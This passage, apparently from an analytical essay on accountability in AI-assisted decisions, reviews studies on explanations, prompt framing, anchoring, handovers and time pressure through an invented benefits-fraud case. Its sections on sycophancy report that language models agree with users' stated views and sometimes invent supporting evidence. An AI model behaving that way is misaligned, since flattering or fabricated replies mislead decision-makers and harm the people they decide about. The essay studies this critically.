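Accountability also requires the person to explain the decision afterwards, and an AI system's explanation can affect what they say. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. Finally, they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

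GPT-4o gave participants correct advice every time, but for one group the researchers had it write explanations that attributed features of another style to the building. These explanations were false about architecture, which is different from being unfaithful to the model. The researchers chose errors that people could not detect from the picture alone, but participants could click a button to read an accurate description of each style.

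| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had support, people with incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones, but not significantly worse than people with advice alone. All the advice was correct, so anyone who followed it every time would have scored 100%. The high score for people with correct explanations therefore doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

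The researchers had predicted that incorrect explanations would make people less accurate later, when they worked without the AI. Their abstract suggests that this happened, but the third column shows that people who had seen incorrect explanations were not significantly less accurate than any other group. The evidence that incorrect explanations harmed people's reasoning is slightly stronger. People who had seen them described the styles significantly less well than those who had seen only advice, though not significantly less well than either of the other groups.

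If this result holds up, it creates a problem for any forum that relies on the decision-maker's testimony. Someone can reach the right answer with an AI system and then sincerely give the wrong reasons for it. The same could happen to a caseworker who spends several months learning from explanations what fraud supposedly looks like.

### When explanations do help

Buijsman accepts that feature contributions and counterfactuals have improved performance little or not at all. But he points to experiments by Vasconcelos and co-authors and by de Jong and co-authors that used explanations designed for the task to make the AI's answer easier to check. With these explanations, people followed wrong advice less often and performed better overall.

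He also describes an experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Some saw only its answers, and others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more from the start, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. Marusich and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because the tasks differ. A reader can find a mistake in a puzzle by following the steps, but nobody can work out from a student's study time and family background whether that student passed.

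The third premise therefore seems true of some tasks and false of others, depending on whether the reader can verify the explanation.

### The parole experiment

The parole study by Daish and colleagues appears to be evidence for a different benefit. They recruited 48 Americans without professional expertise, split equally by race (Black or white) and by sex. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to a series of candidates. The candidates' profiles came from real criminal records, which the researchers had rebalanced so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and the chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The order of these conditions varied.

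For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, ignoring which group had the higher accuracy. The average gaps fell sharply, and the researchers concluded that fairness explanations had reduced bias.

Luck alone can produce large gaps on this measure when a participant makes few decisions. With eight decisions, a participant judges only four candidates of each race. An unbiased person will often get three right in one group and two in the other, which is a gap of 25 percentage points. The last column below gives the average gap for someone who is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race or sex. It is the expected value of $|X-Y|/m$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the numbers of correct decisions in the two groups and $m$ is the number of candidates in each.

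| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

In every condition, the observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate as gaps due to chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter significantly, but the comparison with chance suggests that those unequal numbers could account for the whole improvement. That would also explain why the gap by sex fell as much as the gap by race, although the charts dealt only with ethnic bias.

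Decisions to deny parole became more accurate too, from 45% correct when people decided alone to 63% with the charts, but this increase is also hard to interpret. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who denied parole to at least one candidate and was right more than half of the time overall must have been right in more than half of their denials. Since overall accuracy was 60%, the 45% average may mean that the calculation gave a zero to participants who denied nobody, and such participants become rarer with more decisions.

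Even if the charts did make people fairer, they can't have helped people recognise bad advice, because the researchers generated them with random numbers and simulated the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60% in every condition, and people agreed with the AI about equally often with the chart (57%) and without it (59%). Any real effect would more likely come from the reminder that bias is possible. The researchers believe varying the order of the conditions rules this out, but a better test would be to compare the chart with a plain written warning. If the warning worked equally well, organisations could make decisions fairer without explaining any model.

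### Blame without control

Even if an explanation helps a person recognise bad advice, it may be unfair to hold that person accountable for the result. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations produced after a decision can lead people to blame those who had little control over it.

They argue that a system that appears to give reasons looks more like something that can deserve blame, because people blame others partly for the reasons they acted on. This draws attention away from the companies that built the system. The rest of their argument is mostly about the people the decisions affect. Counterfactual explanations aim to give these people some control by telling them what to change. If they can't make the change, they gain no control but may now appear partly responsible for the outcome.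 In the invented case, a letter saying "with complete documents, your claim would have scored 30" makes the refusal look like the claimant's fault, even if the office mislaid the documents.

Lima and colleagues say less about the users of these systems, but they observe that users have power over the people they decide about, depend on the designers, and may absorb the designers' responsibility because they are closest to the harmful decision. An explanation could add to this. A caseworker who was given one can no longer say that the score was a mystery, and it looks as if they could have caught the error, whether or not they had a realistic chance of doing so.

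Companies could exploit this. Martens and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose self-driving car is involved in a crash. The manufacturer offers explanations that could be entirely true, citing poor road conditions and human error, but leaves out the car's delayed braking.

The risk that explanations shift blame onto the AI is credible, but the psychological evidence for it is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harmful decisions, including one in which they blamed a system that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a human judge. These studies concern AI systems in general and don't test whether an explanation increases the blame. In the car experiment, people who found the system more transparent did assign it more responsibility, but the correlation between seeing explanations and assigning responsibility to the AI was only 0.10.

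### Knowledge and responsibility

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) defend something close to the fourth premise in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Their main example is Herbert, a human resources manager whose company uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The system ranks April, a Black woman, last, possibly because of her race and gender. Baum and colleagues want somebody to be morally responsible if this happens, because the prospect of blame encourages people to decide carefully and because April should be able to demand an apology and amends from someone who wronged her.

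The developers may not be the right people to hold responsible. The problem of many hands applies to them too, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this particular result. They may even have built the least biased system possible, which still fails in rare cases. Baum and his co-authors conclude that a person should often make the final decision, because that person sees the recommendation and can reject it.

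That isn't enough, because responsibility also has a knowledge condition. People are directly responsible for an action only if they know, or are in a position to know, what they are doing and what is likely to follow. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour through an unforeseeable fault is not to blame for the injury. If Herbert sees only a ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he has no way of knowing that he is doing so. An explanation showing that race influenced the ranking would give him that knowledge.

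This is a good argument that explanations can be necessary for responsibility, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient, and Baum and his co-authors don't claim that it does. They distinguish the knowledge condition from the control condition, and say that their approach relies on knowledge. Lima and colleagues are mostly worried about control. They can both be right, because Herbert needs an explanation to know what he is doing and also needs the power to do something else.

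Much also depends on what "in a position to know" means. If Herbert has an explanation on his screen and doesn't read it, he is arguably in a position to know, and his ignorance is his own fault. But if most careful managers would read the same explanation and still miss the discrimination, it is hard to say that Herbert is in a position to know, however much information he has. The experiments with cars and students suggest that such misses may be common.

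Baum and colleagues allow exceptions for very low stakes and for extreme time pressure, as when a self-driving car has to react before a person could take in an explanation. A caseworker with eight minutes has more time than that, but the reason for the second exception, that people lack the time to use an explanation, can apply in an office too.

### Outcomes and oversight

Buijsman defends explainability with less emphasis on blame. He argues that what matters is the accuracy of the final decisions, which people make using the system's output. This is his reply to philosophers who accept an opaque system if it is accurate enough, just as doctors use treatments that work for unknown reasons. In one experiment he cites, people trying to identify deceptive hotel reviews with the help of an 86% accurate AI system were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without it. This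 was largely because those with the system kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort with the better system.

These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee good decisions, but not that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman admits that the evidence for this is limited. He adds that people explain themselves to one another when the stakes are high, and probably wouldn't bother if it didn't help. That is suggestive, but people who explain themselves can be questioned further and may suffer for giving a false answer.

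His argument about contesting decisions is more convincing. An organisation can publish a system's goals, error rates and known biases without explaining any particular output, and people could then object to the system as a whole. But that wouldn't help April much, because she needs to know what counted against her. A system with good overall statistics can still have treated her unfairly.

This defence also leads to a different conclusion from the one the four premises were meant to support. If explanations help an organisation supervise its decisions and correct its mistakes, the organisation has a duty to provide them, but it doesn't follow that an employee who receives one takes on the blame for whatever goes wrong.

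### Explaining a system and justifying its use

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that the demand for explanations is often misplaced. They draw on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, whether good or bad, and normative reasons, which justify the act. Explaining a decision requires motivating reasons, which methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to supply. Babic and his co-authors think these methods supply normative reasons at most, because they construct a rationale after the event. Justifying a decision requires only normative reasons, which people can give even when the model is opaque.

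Two of their examples show why an explanation may leave the ethical question unanswered. In one, a hospital uses a model to predict when patients will die. Explaining the calculation to a patient doesn't settle whether the hospital should have told them the prediction at all. In the other, a model allocates donated organs. The main ethical issue is whether the resulting distribution is acceptable, and explaining how the model works can't settle that.

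They compare justification with the work of an appeal court. The appeal judge looks for legal errors and checks whether the stated reasons are sound, but generally doesn't try to discover what truly motivated the trial judge. A forum could treat a caseworker's decision the same way. If the file supports the refusal, it may not matter that the caseworker first noticed the problem because of an opaque score.

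This works less well when the motive itself is what makes the decision wrong. Herbert might find respectable reasons for rejecting April in almost any application, and a review of those reasons alone would miss the discrimination. They also imagine a fair and transparent system for allocating organs that arbitrarily penalises patients who drive red sports cars. They conclude that understanding isn't sufficient for trust, because learning about this penalty would make people trust the system less. That is true, but understanding the system would also show people that they shouldn't trust it.

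Babic and colleagues are more persuasive about who has to answer for what. Whether a benefits office is justified in scoring its claimants for fraud at all depends on the benefits and harms of doing so. The caseworker didn't choose the system and can't justify its use by explaining one score. The managers and officials who chose it have to justify using it, even if every explanation the caseworker sees is perfect.

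### What remains of the argument

The four premises support the claim that a person can fairly be held accountable for accepting bad AI advice if the explanation pointed to something they could check, they had a real opportunity to check it and act on what they found, and a careful colleague in the same position would probably have noticed the error. The premises don't support a general rule that receiving an explanation is enough to make someone accountable for AI advice.

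The form of an explanation determines what a person can check. An explanation such as "Missing documents: 22.5 points" lets the caseworker check whether documents are missing, but not whether missing documents are a good sign of fraud or whether 22.5 is a sensible number. An alleged inconsistency between two pages of the file is easier to check, but the caseworker may still need to ask the claimant the reason for it, and so needs the authority to postpone the decision.

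An organisation can find out what a careful colleague would notice by putting files with known errors among the ordinary ones and recording how often staff catch them, with and without explanations. Lima and colleagues similarly recommend testing explanations on the people who will use them and the people the decisions affect. If most staff miss the planted errors even with explanations, the explanation is a poor basis for blaming someone who missed a real one, and the organisation has learned that its safeguard doesn't work.

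Matschak and colleagues suggest further measures, such as having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation and justify any change of mind. Recording a judgement first is sensible because a forum can then see what the advice changed, but it probably isn't enough to prevent errors. Participants in the car experiment formed their own judgements before they saw the advice, and on average each still gave up about one correct answer in twelve tasks.

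## How prompts, order and handovers shape a decision

In the invented case, the refusal might depend on what the caseworker asked the language model and whether they saw the fraud score before or after reading the file, but an explanation of the score would be the same either way. Researchers have tested how prompts and the order of information affect decisions, but the main source on handovers is an untested theory.

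### What a request leaves out

The caseworker's prompt was "list the inconsistencies in this file". The model's answer should leave out a tenancy agreement that confirms the claimant's address, because the agreement is consistent with the rest of the file. If the prompt had been "assess whether this claim meets the rules", the answer should have mentioned it. The model could therefore answer the caseworker's prompt correctly and still give only reasons to doubt the claim.

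People do something similar with search engines. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe earlier research on people who search for, say, "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". Such searches return results that fit what people already believed, and people neither notice nor correct for the slant.

The caseworker's prompt also assumes that the file contains inconsistencies. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested how models handle false assumptions. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. A language model then judged whether each reply agreed with the claim.

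Even models that reason before answering left 26 to 42% of the false claims unchallenged, and 37 to 70% when the user demanded an article. The researchers also read 240 of the failures by two of the models and found invented evidence in about 12%, almost always when the user had requested a text supporting the claim. The caseworker makes a similar request, for something that exists only if the assumption is true. The rates may not apply to the caseworker's model, though, because it has a file to check and the researchers ran their tests in December 2025 on models that are no longer the best available.

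The wording of a question can affect a model's answer even when the question contains no false assumption. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models about the same facts in many different ways, using material from law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one legal example, someone wants to sue a national chain in a small claims court and doesn't know which office to name. The correct category is "courts", but in the paper's illustration the model answers yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?" A clerk using that model to sort enquiries would file this one under whichever category they asked about first.

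Kim and colleagues report that a model can have high average accuracy and still almost never answer every version of a question correctly. This standard is strict because they wrote at least 54 yes-or-no versions for many of the cases. If a model got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases ($0.95^{54} \approx 0.06$). A near-zero score alone is therefore not evidence that wording has a large effect, and the individual examples are more informative.

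### Agreement with the user

A prompt can also reveal what the user thinks, and models tend to favour replies that affirm it, a tendency called sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) measured it with 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions with short, definite answers. The models were right 57% of the time on average when the prompt contained no opinion. Accuracy fell to 28% when the prompt included a wrong answer in the form "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"

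Part of that drop may come from the model reading the question literally, since the user has just said what "we" think. But attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert, which avoids that ambiguity, still lowered accuracy by 16 points. Wordings that invoked the user's own expertise or authority, or put pressure on the model, had nearly the same effect as each other. How often the model followed an opinion also depended on how sure the user sounded, and "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive wording.

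*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared questions with statements that had the same content, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" and "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". The researchers wrote 440 prompts on debatable topics and had two language models grade the replies for sycophancy. Sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for statements and other non-questions than for questions, and rose with the certainty the user expressed.

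Some of this difference is built into the measure. The graders checked whether replies agreed too much or avoided disagreement, and a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. The practical advice is still useful, because having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. An office could build that step into its software instead of relying on each caseworker to remember it.

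Newer models have improved in one narrow respect. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, many of them recent, on 20 choices between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat or two job offers. In five of six model families, older models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, right?" about as often as with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", or more often, while newer models agreed with the leading version less often than with the neutral one. Newer models in these families therefore seem to resist users who are seeking approval.

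The resistance disappears when the user words the same choice differently. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. For one recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the "right?" version lowered agreement by 28 points and the "I've settled" version raised it by 48. Parikh concludes that the models are responding to how the sentence is constructed, but can't tell whether they learned this as a surface cue. Two caseworkers who both reveal that they intend to refuse a case could get different answers if one writes "I'm going to refuse this one, is that correct?" and the other writes "this should be refused, right?"

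Parikh also found that even the wording of the neutral question affected the answers. The share of yes answers was 48% for "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the prompt named both options, and 71% for "Should I go with Luna?" An office therefore can't avoid the problem by prescribing one neutral prompt for everybody, because it still has to choose a wording and be able to justify it.

A slanted prompt does not always slant the answer. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports on models that advised investors about suspicious offers. An investor's obvious wish to go ahead did not significantly suppress the models' warnings, even under a standing instruction to maximise user satisfaction. However, the offers matched recognised types of fraud, so the right answer was clear. According to the paper, wishful framing may have more effect in ambiguous cases.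 A benefits file with two addresses is probably such a case.

### Whether a slanted reply changes the decision

A sycophantic reply does no harm if the reader sees through it. Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational reader can be misled. Suppose somebody has seen some initial evidence $d_0$, forms a hypothesis $h^*$ and tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with an example $d_1$ chosen to fit $h^*$, but the person takes the example for independent evidence and updates their beliefs in the normal way. Averaged over everyone who might do this, the result is

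$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\bigr] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

The average belief in each hypothesis $h$ does not change, so the group has learned nothing. But each person keeps receiving examples that fit their own hypothesis and grows more confident in it. A caseworker who suspects fraud and asks only for inconsistencies is in a similar position.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and received another sequence from a chatbot. When the sequences were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When GPT-5.1 behaved as it normally does, only 5.9% did, close to the 8.4% for a version instructed to confirm people's guesses.

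Confirmation can't be the whole explanation, because a version that gave people sequences contradicting their guesses raised the success rate only to 14.1%, not significantly higher than the rate with the confirming version. The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, including how to invest, how much to give away and what the stock market would do. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning.

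Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. A deliberately more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it compared with no chat.

Their explanation is that people expect flattery, discount it, and learn from the information that remains. This is strong evidence that a slanted reply doesn't always lead to a worse decision. It is less reassuring for the claimant in the invented case, because Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot still raised some opposing arguments, while a list of inconsistencies contains none. People's choices also moved closer together when the chatbot raised a larger share of those arguments. The caseworker can give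 the list less weight, but that won't supply information about a tenancy agreement the list left out.

To discount the reply, a reader also has to know which way it is biased. The caseworker knows what they asked for, but a manager who sees only the list might take it for a balanced review of the file.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In the invented case, the caseworker sees the score as soon as they open the claim. People often adjust too little from the first answer they see, a bias known as anchoring. They may also read the rest of the file looking for whatever would explain that answer. The obvious remedy is to have people reach their own judgement before seeing the score, a form of what researchers call cognitive forcing.

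Early experiments favoured cognitive forcing. Hill cites one from 2021, by Buçinca and co-authors, in which it reduced overreliance, although participants liked it less. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies in which delaying the AI's advice, or asking for a provisional decision first, could make people accept less of the advice, whether it was right or wrong, without making them better at spotting errors. Accepting less advice helps only if the AI is wrong in a good share of the cases where it and the person disagree.

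When the AI is good, judging before seeing its opinion may make people less accurate. In a randomised trial on diagnosis, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources only, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. But clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about 9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so moving closer to its opinion was usually a good idea.

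A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested the opposite situation, in which the AI gets steadily worse. The figures come from a commentary by Neely (2026), *A human in the loop is not a control*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system to help classify heart sounds, and lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. One physician in eight mentioned the system's decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it in reply to a direct question.

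One group formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the final block, the AI was wrong on every case, so people had to reject its advice to be right. Those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. If judging first makes people reject more advice of every kind, it should have helped most in this block.

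One possible reason is that the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the final block. This may have made the physicians' own first judgements less accurate, so the AI's wrong answers would sometimes have seemed to confirm them. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since there were only 48 physicians and Neely gives no margin of error. Neely mentions other limits: the task tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. An organisation can't assume that judging first will protect people from a failing system, though the trial doesn't show that it is harmful.

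Recording people's judgement before they see AI advice makes it easier to measure the effect of the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two ways to calculate how often people accept advice. If participants gave a first judgement, researchers can count how many of those who disagreed with the AI changed their minds. Otherwise, they need a comparison group without AI. Suppose 40% of that group disagree with the advice the AI would have given on a case, compared with 10% of people who saw the advice. The advice removed 30 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of 75%.

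The comparison works for groups but can't show whether one person changed their mind. An office that displays the score first might learn that scores often sway its staff, but still not know whether the score swayed a particular caseworker on a particular claim.

### Combining independent judgements

The person and the AI could also decide separately, with neither trying to persuade the other. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple procedure for decisions with two possible answers:

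1. A person and the AI each decide, without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that is the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Let $p_H$ be the probability that a person is right and $p_M$ the probability that the AI is right. If everyone's errors are independent, the procedure gives the right answer with probability

$$\pi = p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)\,p_M\,p_H.$$

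The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time. That is better than the AI alone, and better than a majority vote of three people, which would be right 78.4% of the time. The procedure needs a second person in 38% of cases, so it uses an average of 1.38 people per decision. The vote uses an average of 2.42, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

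In practice, errors are seldom independent, because cases that are hard for one person tend to be hard for everyone, and sometimes for the AI too. Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, political forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets. An organisation that cared only about average accuracy would use the AI alone, so the case for the procedure depends on wanting a person to approve each decision.

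The researchers combined answers that people had already given separately, so nobody acted as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would probably know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might guess which answer came from the AI.

If the AI failed completely, as in the heart-sound trial, $p_M$ would be 0 and the procedure would be right only when both the first person and the tiebreaker were right. If each is right 70% of the time, that happens in 49% of cases, which is worse than one person working alone. But the share of cases that need a tiebreaker would rise from 38% to 70%, and even a manager who couldn't make a diagnosis could notice that. According to Neely, the paper on the trial also favours monitoring at the level of the organisation, where patterns across thousands of decisions are visible.

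Berger and colleagues say that the procedure guarantees accountability because at least one person approves every decision. It can't guarantee accountability by Bovens's definition, because it includes no forum. But it does ensure that somebody reached the decision without seeing the AI's answer, so a forum could question a person who had their own reasons.

The benefits office would still control much of the outcome, because the procedure would require it to choose a cut-off that turns the fraud score into a yes or no. If the cut-off were so low that the system flagged every claim, one caseworker's refusal would be enough to refuse a claim. If it were so high that the system flagged none, both caseworkers would have to refuse. A claimant would therefore be more likely to be refused under the low cut-off, even with the same model and staff.

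### What handovers lose

In the cases so far, the person deciding has seen the AI's output, but in many organisations the person who approves a decision sees only a summary of that output, or a summary of a summary. Hill's theory concerns what happens to doubts and conditions as the output is summarised.

In Hill's example, an analysis of several options shows, with moderate confidence, that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. By the time this finding reaches the executive, it has become "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". Hill calls this "qualification attrition", the loss or weakening of assumptions, uncertainties, dependencies and dissent as people and AI systems rework an analysis. It can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. The analyst may have been careful, the AI system may have summarised accurately,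 and the manager may have shortened the text as any manager would.

The condition about the supplier can remain in a one-page summary or be hard to find in a 200-page report, so shortening is not in itself the problem. According to Hill, this process predates AI, but AI can intensify it by producing more intermediate texts, producing them faster and making them look complete.

Hill calls the result a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds that matter for a justified decision and the grounds that the person authorising it can find, understand and challenge. The gap is specific to a role, so the same report might leave a large gap for a committee that sees only the last page and a small one for a committee that can question the analyst.

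Suppose the model's output in the invented case had included the two addresses in the file and a note that the claimant may have moved between filling in two forms. In the ordinary course of work, the caseworker might enter this as "address discrepancy", leaving out the possible innocent explanation, and a manager reviewing refusals might then take the entry to mean that the claimant made a false statement.

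### Explainable systems with large gaps

Hill points out that a process can have a large gap even if the system is explainable, and a small one even if it is opaque. Suppose the fraud model comes with exact feature contributions for every score, and its developers warned in a technical report that it is unreliable for people who have recently moved. If the caseworker sees the contributions but not the warning, the gap is large, although every explanation is correct. If instead nobody can explain the model, the gap could still be small, provided the caseworker's screen shows how often the model is wrong about similar claims and when it tends to fail, and the caseworker can ask for a check.

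The person approving a decision may need to know the model's limits more than its reasoning, and whether they learn about those limits depends on the organisation. This counts against the view that accountability depends mainly on explaining the model, although people like April, the rejected job applicant, still need explanations.

### Hill's four dimensions of governance

Hill proposes that organisations manage this process in four ways, which different people may carry out.

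| Dimension | What it involves | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary setting | Deciding where staff may use AI, on what assumptions, and when they must escalate or stop | Staff start treating a tool for summarising files as a check on their accuracy |
| Interpretive challenge | Testing the assumptions, exclusions and values that turned an issue into this particular question | Several outputs seem to confirm one another but share a premise |
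| Reliance calibration | Giving each contribution, human or AI, the weight that evidence of its competence supports | Staff check only whether an output sounds plausible |
| Authorisation with answerability | Connecting the decision to somebody with authority, usable reasons, the power to intervene and a forum that can ask questions | A recommendation takes effect by default, or the record shows only who signed |

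During interpretive challenge, somebody might ask why the office searches files for inconsistencies at all. Hill warns that asking a model to argue the opposite case isn't enough, because the reply may depend on the same model and sources. The results on combining judgements support this, since a second opinion adds less when it shares the errors of the first. Hill also admits that challenge takes time and can delay urgent decisions, and that an approver who had to read every qualification could never approve anything.

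These measures also depend on some good faith. An executive who wants a particular result can choose the evidence that supports it and suppress the rest. Hill recognises that formal procedures may then make the decision look better without improving it.

### An untested theory

Nobody has tested this theory. Hill developed it from existing research and collected no data, and the gap has no established measure. Hill proposes a demanding test, in which a larger gap should lead to worse-supported decisions even when the analysis is equally good and everyone along the way relied on the AI to a reasonable degree. Hill says that if the gap predicts nothing beyond the ordinary quality of decision-making, the theory is only a useful synthesis of older ideas.

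Experiments on prompts provide a little indirect evidence that dropping a hedge during a handover can affect the next model's reply. Dubois and colleagues found that models were more sycophantic when users sounded more certain, and Seo and colleagues found that hedged opinions were the least persuasive. So if a caseworker drops a "possibly" from a text and passes it to another model, that model may endorse the claim more readily. But Parikh found that models agreed more with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with "Luna is the better choice, right?" None of these studies followed a text through an organisation.

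Hill suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could give two groups of approvers the same analysis, keep the qualifications in one group's summary, remove them from the other's, and compare the decisions. The decisions might not differ much, because approvers may skip the qualifications, just as people can see an explanation and learn little from it. In that case, keeping the qualifications in the summary would do little good unless approvers also had a reason to read them.

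## How time pressure and incentives shape a decision

People need both a reason and enough time to read the qualifications in a summary. In the invented case, the office controls both, because it sets the quota of 60 files a day and decides whether a caseworker gains or loses by slowing down over a doubtful file.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

In most of the experiments described so far, people either followed the AI's advice or didn't. When the answer is a number, they can also move part of the way towards it. The usual measure of this is the weight of advice:

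$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}.$$

Suppose a caseworker reads a file and puts the risk of fraud at 40 out of 100, then sees a score of 60 and settles on 52. The caseworker has moved 12 of the 20 points between the two scores, so the weight of the advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely.

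Giving advice a high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If two estimates are independent and about equally reliable, it makes sense to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, cites earlier research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice. It also cites a study in which general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI system's estimates of cancer risk.

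The measure has no value when the advice matches the initial estimate, and it is negative when somebody moves away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1. With $I$ for the initial estimate, $A$ for the advice and $F$ for the final estimate, it is

$$\frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}.$$

Under the normalised formula, the caseworker who went from 40 to 52 still gets 0.6. But a caseworker who distrusted the score and went down from 40 to 30 would get 0.25, which looks like mild reliance, whereas the ordinary formula gives −0.5. An average under the normalised formula can therefore include positive values from people who were resisting the advice.

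### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first did this alone, and two weeks later they saw the same images again with an AI system's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

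In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing wrong advice. In 29 others, an expert corrected a wrong estimate after seeing the right advice. The 560 include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate must be higher among cases where this mistake was possible.

The countdown did not make these mistakes more frequent, as there were 19 with it and 19 without. It did seem to make them worse, with final estimates off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers reported this difference but did not test it. With 19 widely scattered errors in each group, the difference is roughly 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the countdown increased reliance. Across all the images, the average normalised measure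 rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

The AI system also showed the cells it had detected and some explanations of its reasoning, both with and without time pressure. People were given the same kind of explanation in both conditions, but they weighted the AI's advice differently depending on how much time they had. The difference was small, but it supports the view that explaining the model can't fully explain the decision.

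Relying more on the AI when time was short may have been a reasonable strategy overall, even though it made the experts less accurate on the images where the AI was wrong. Working alone, they were off by 13.6 points on average without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 respectively.

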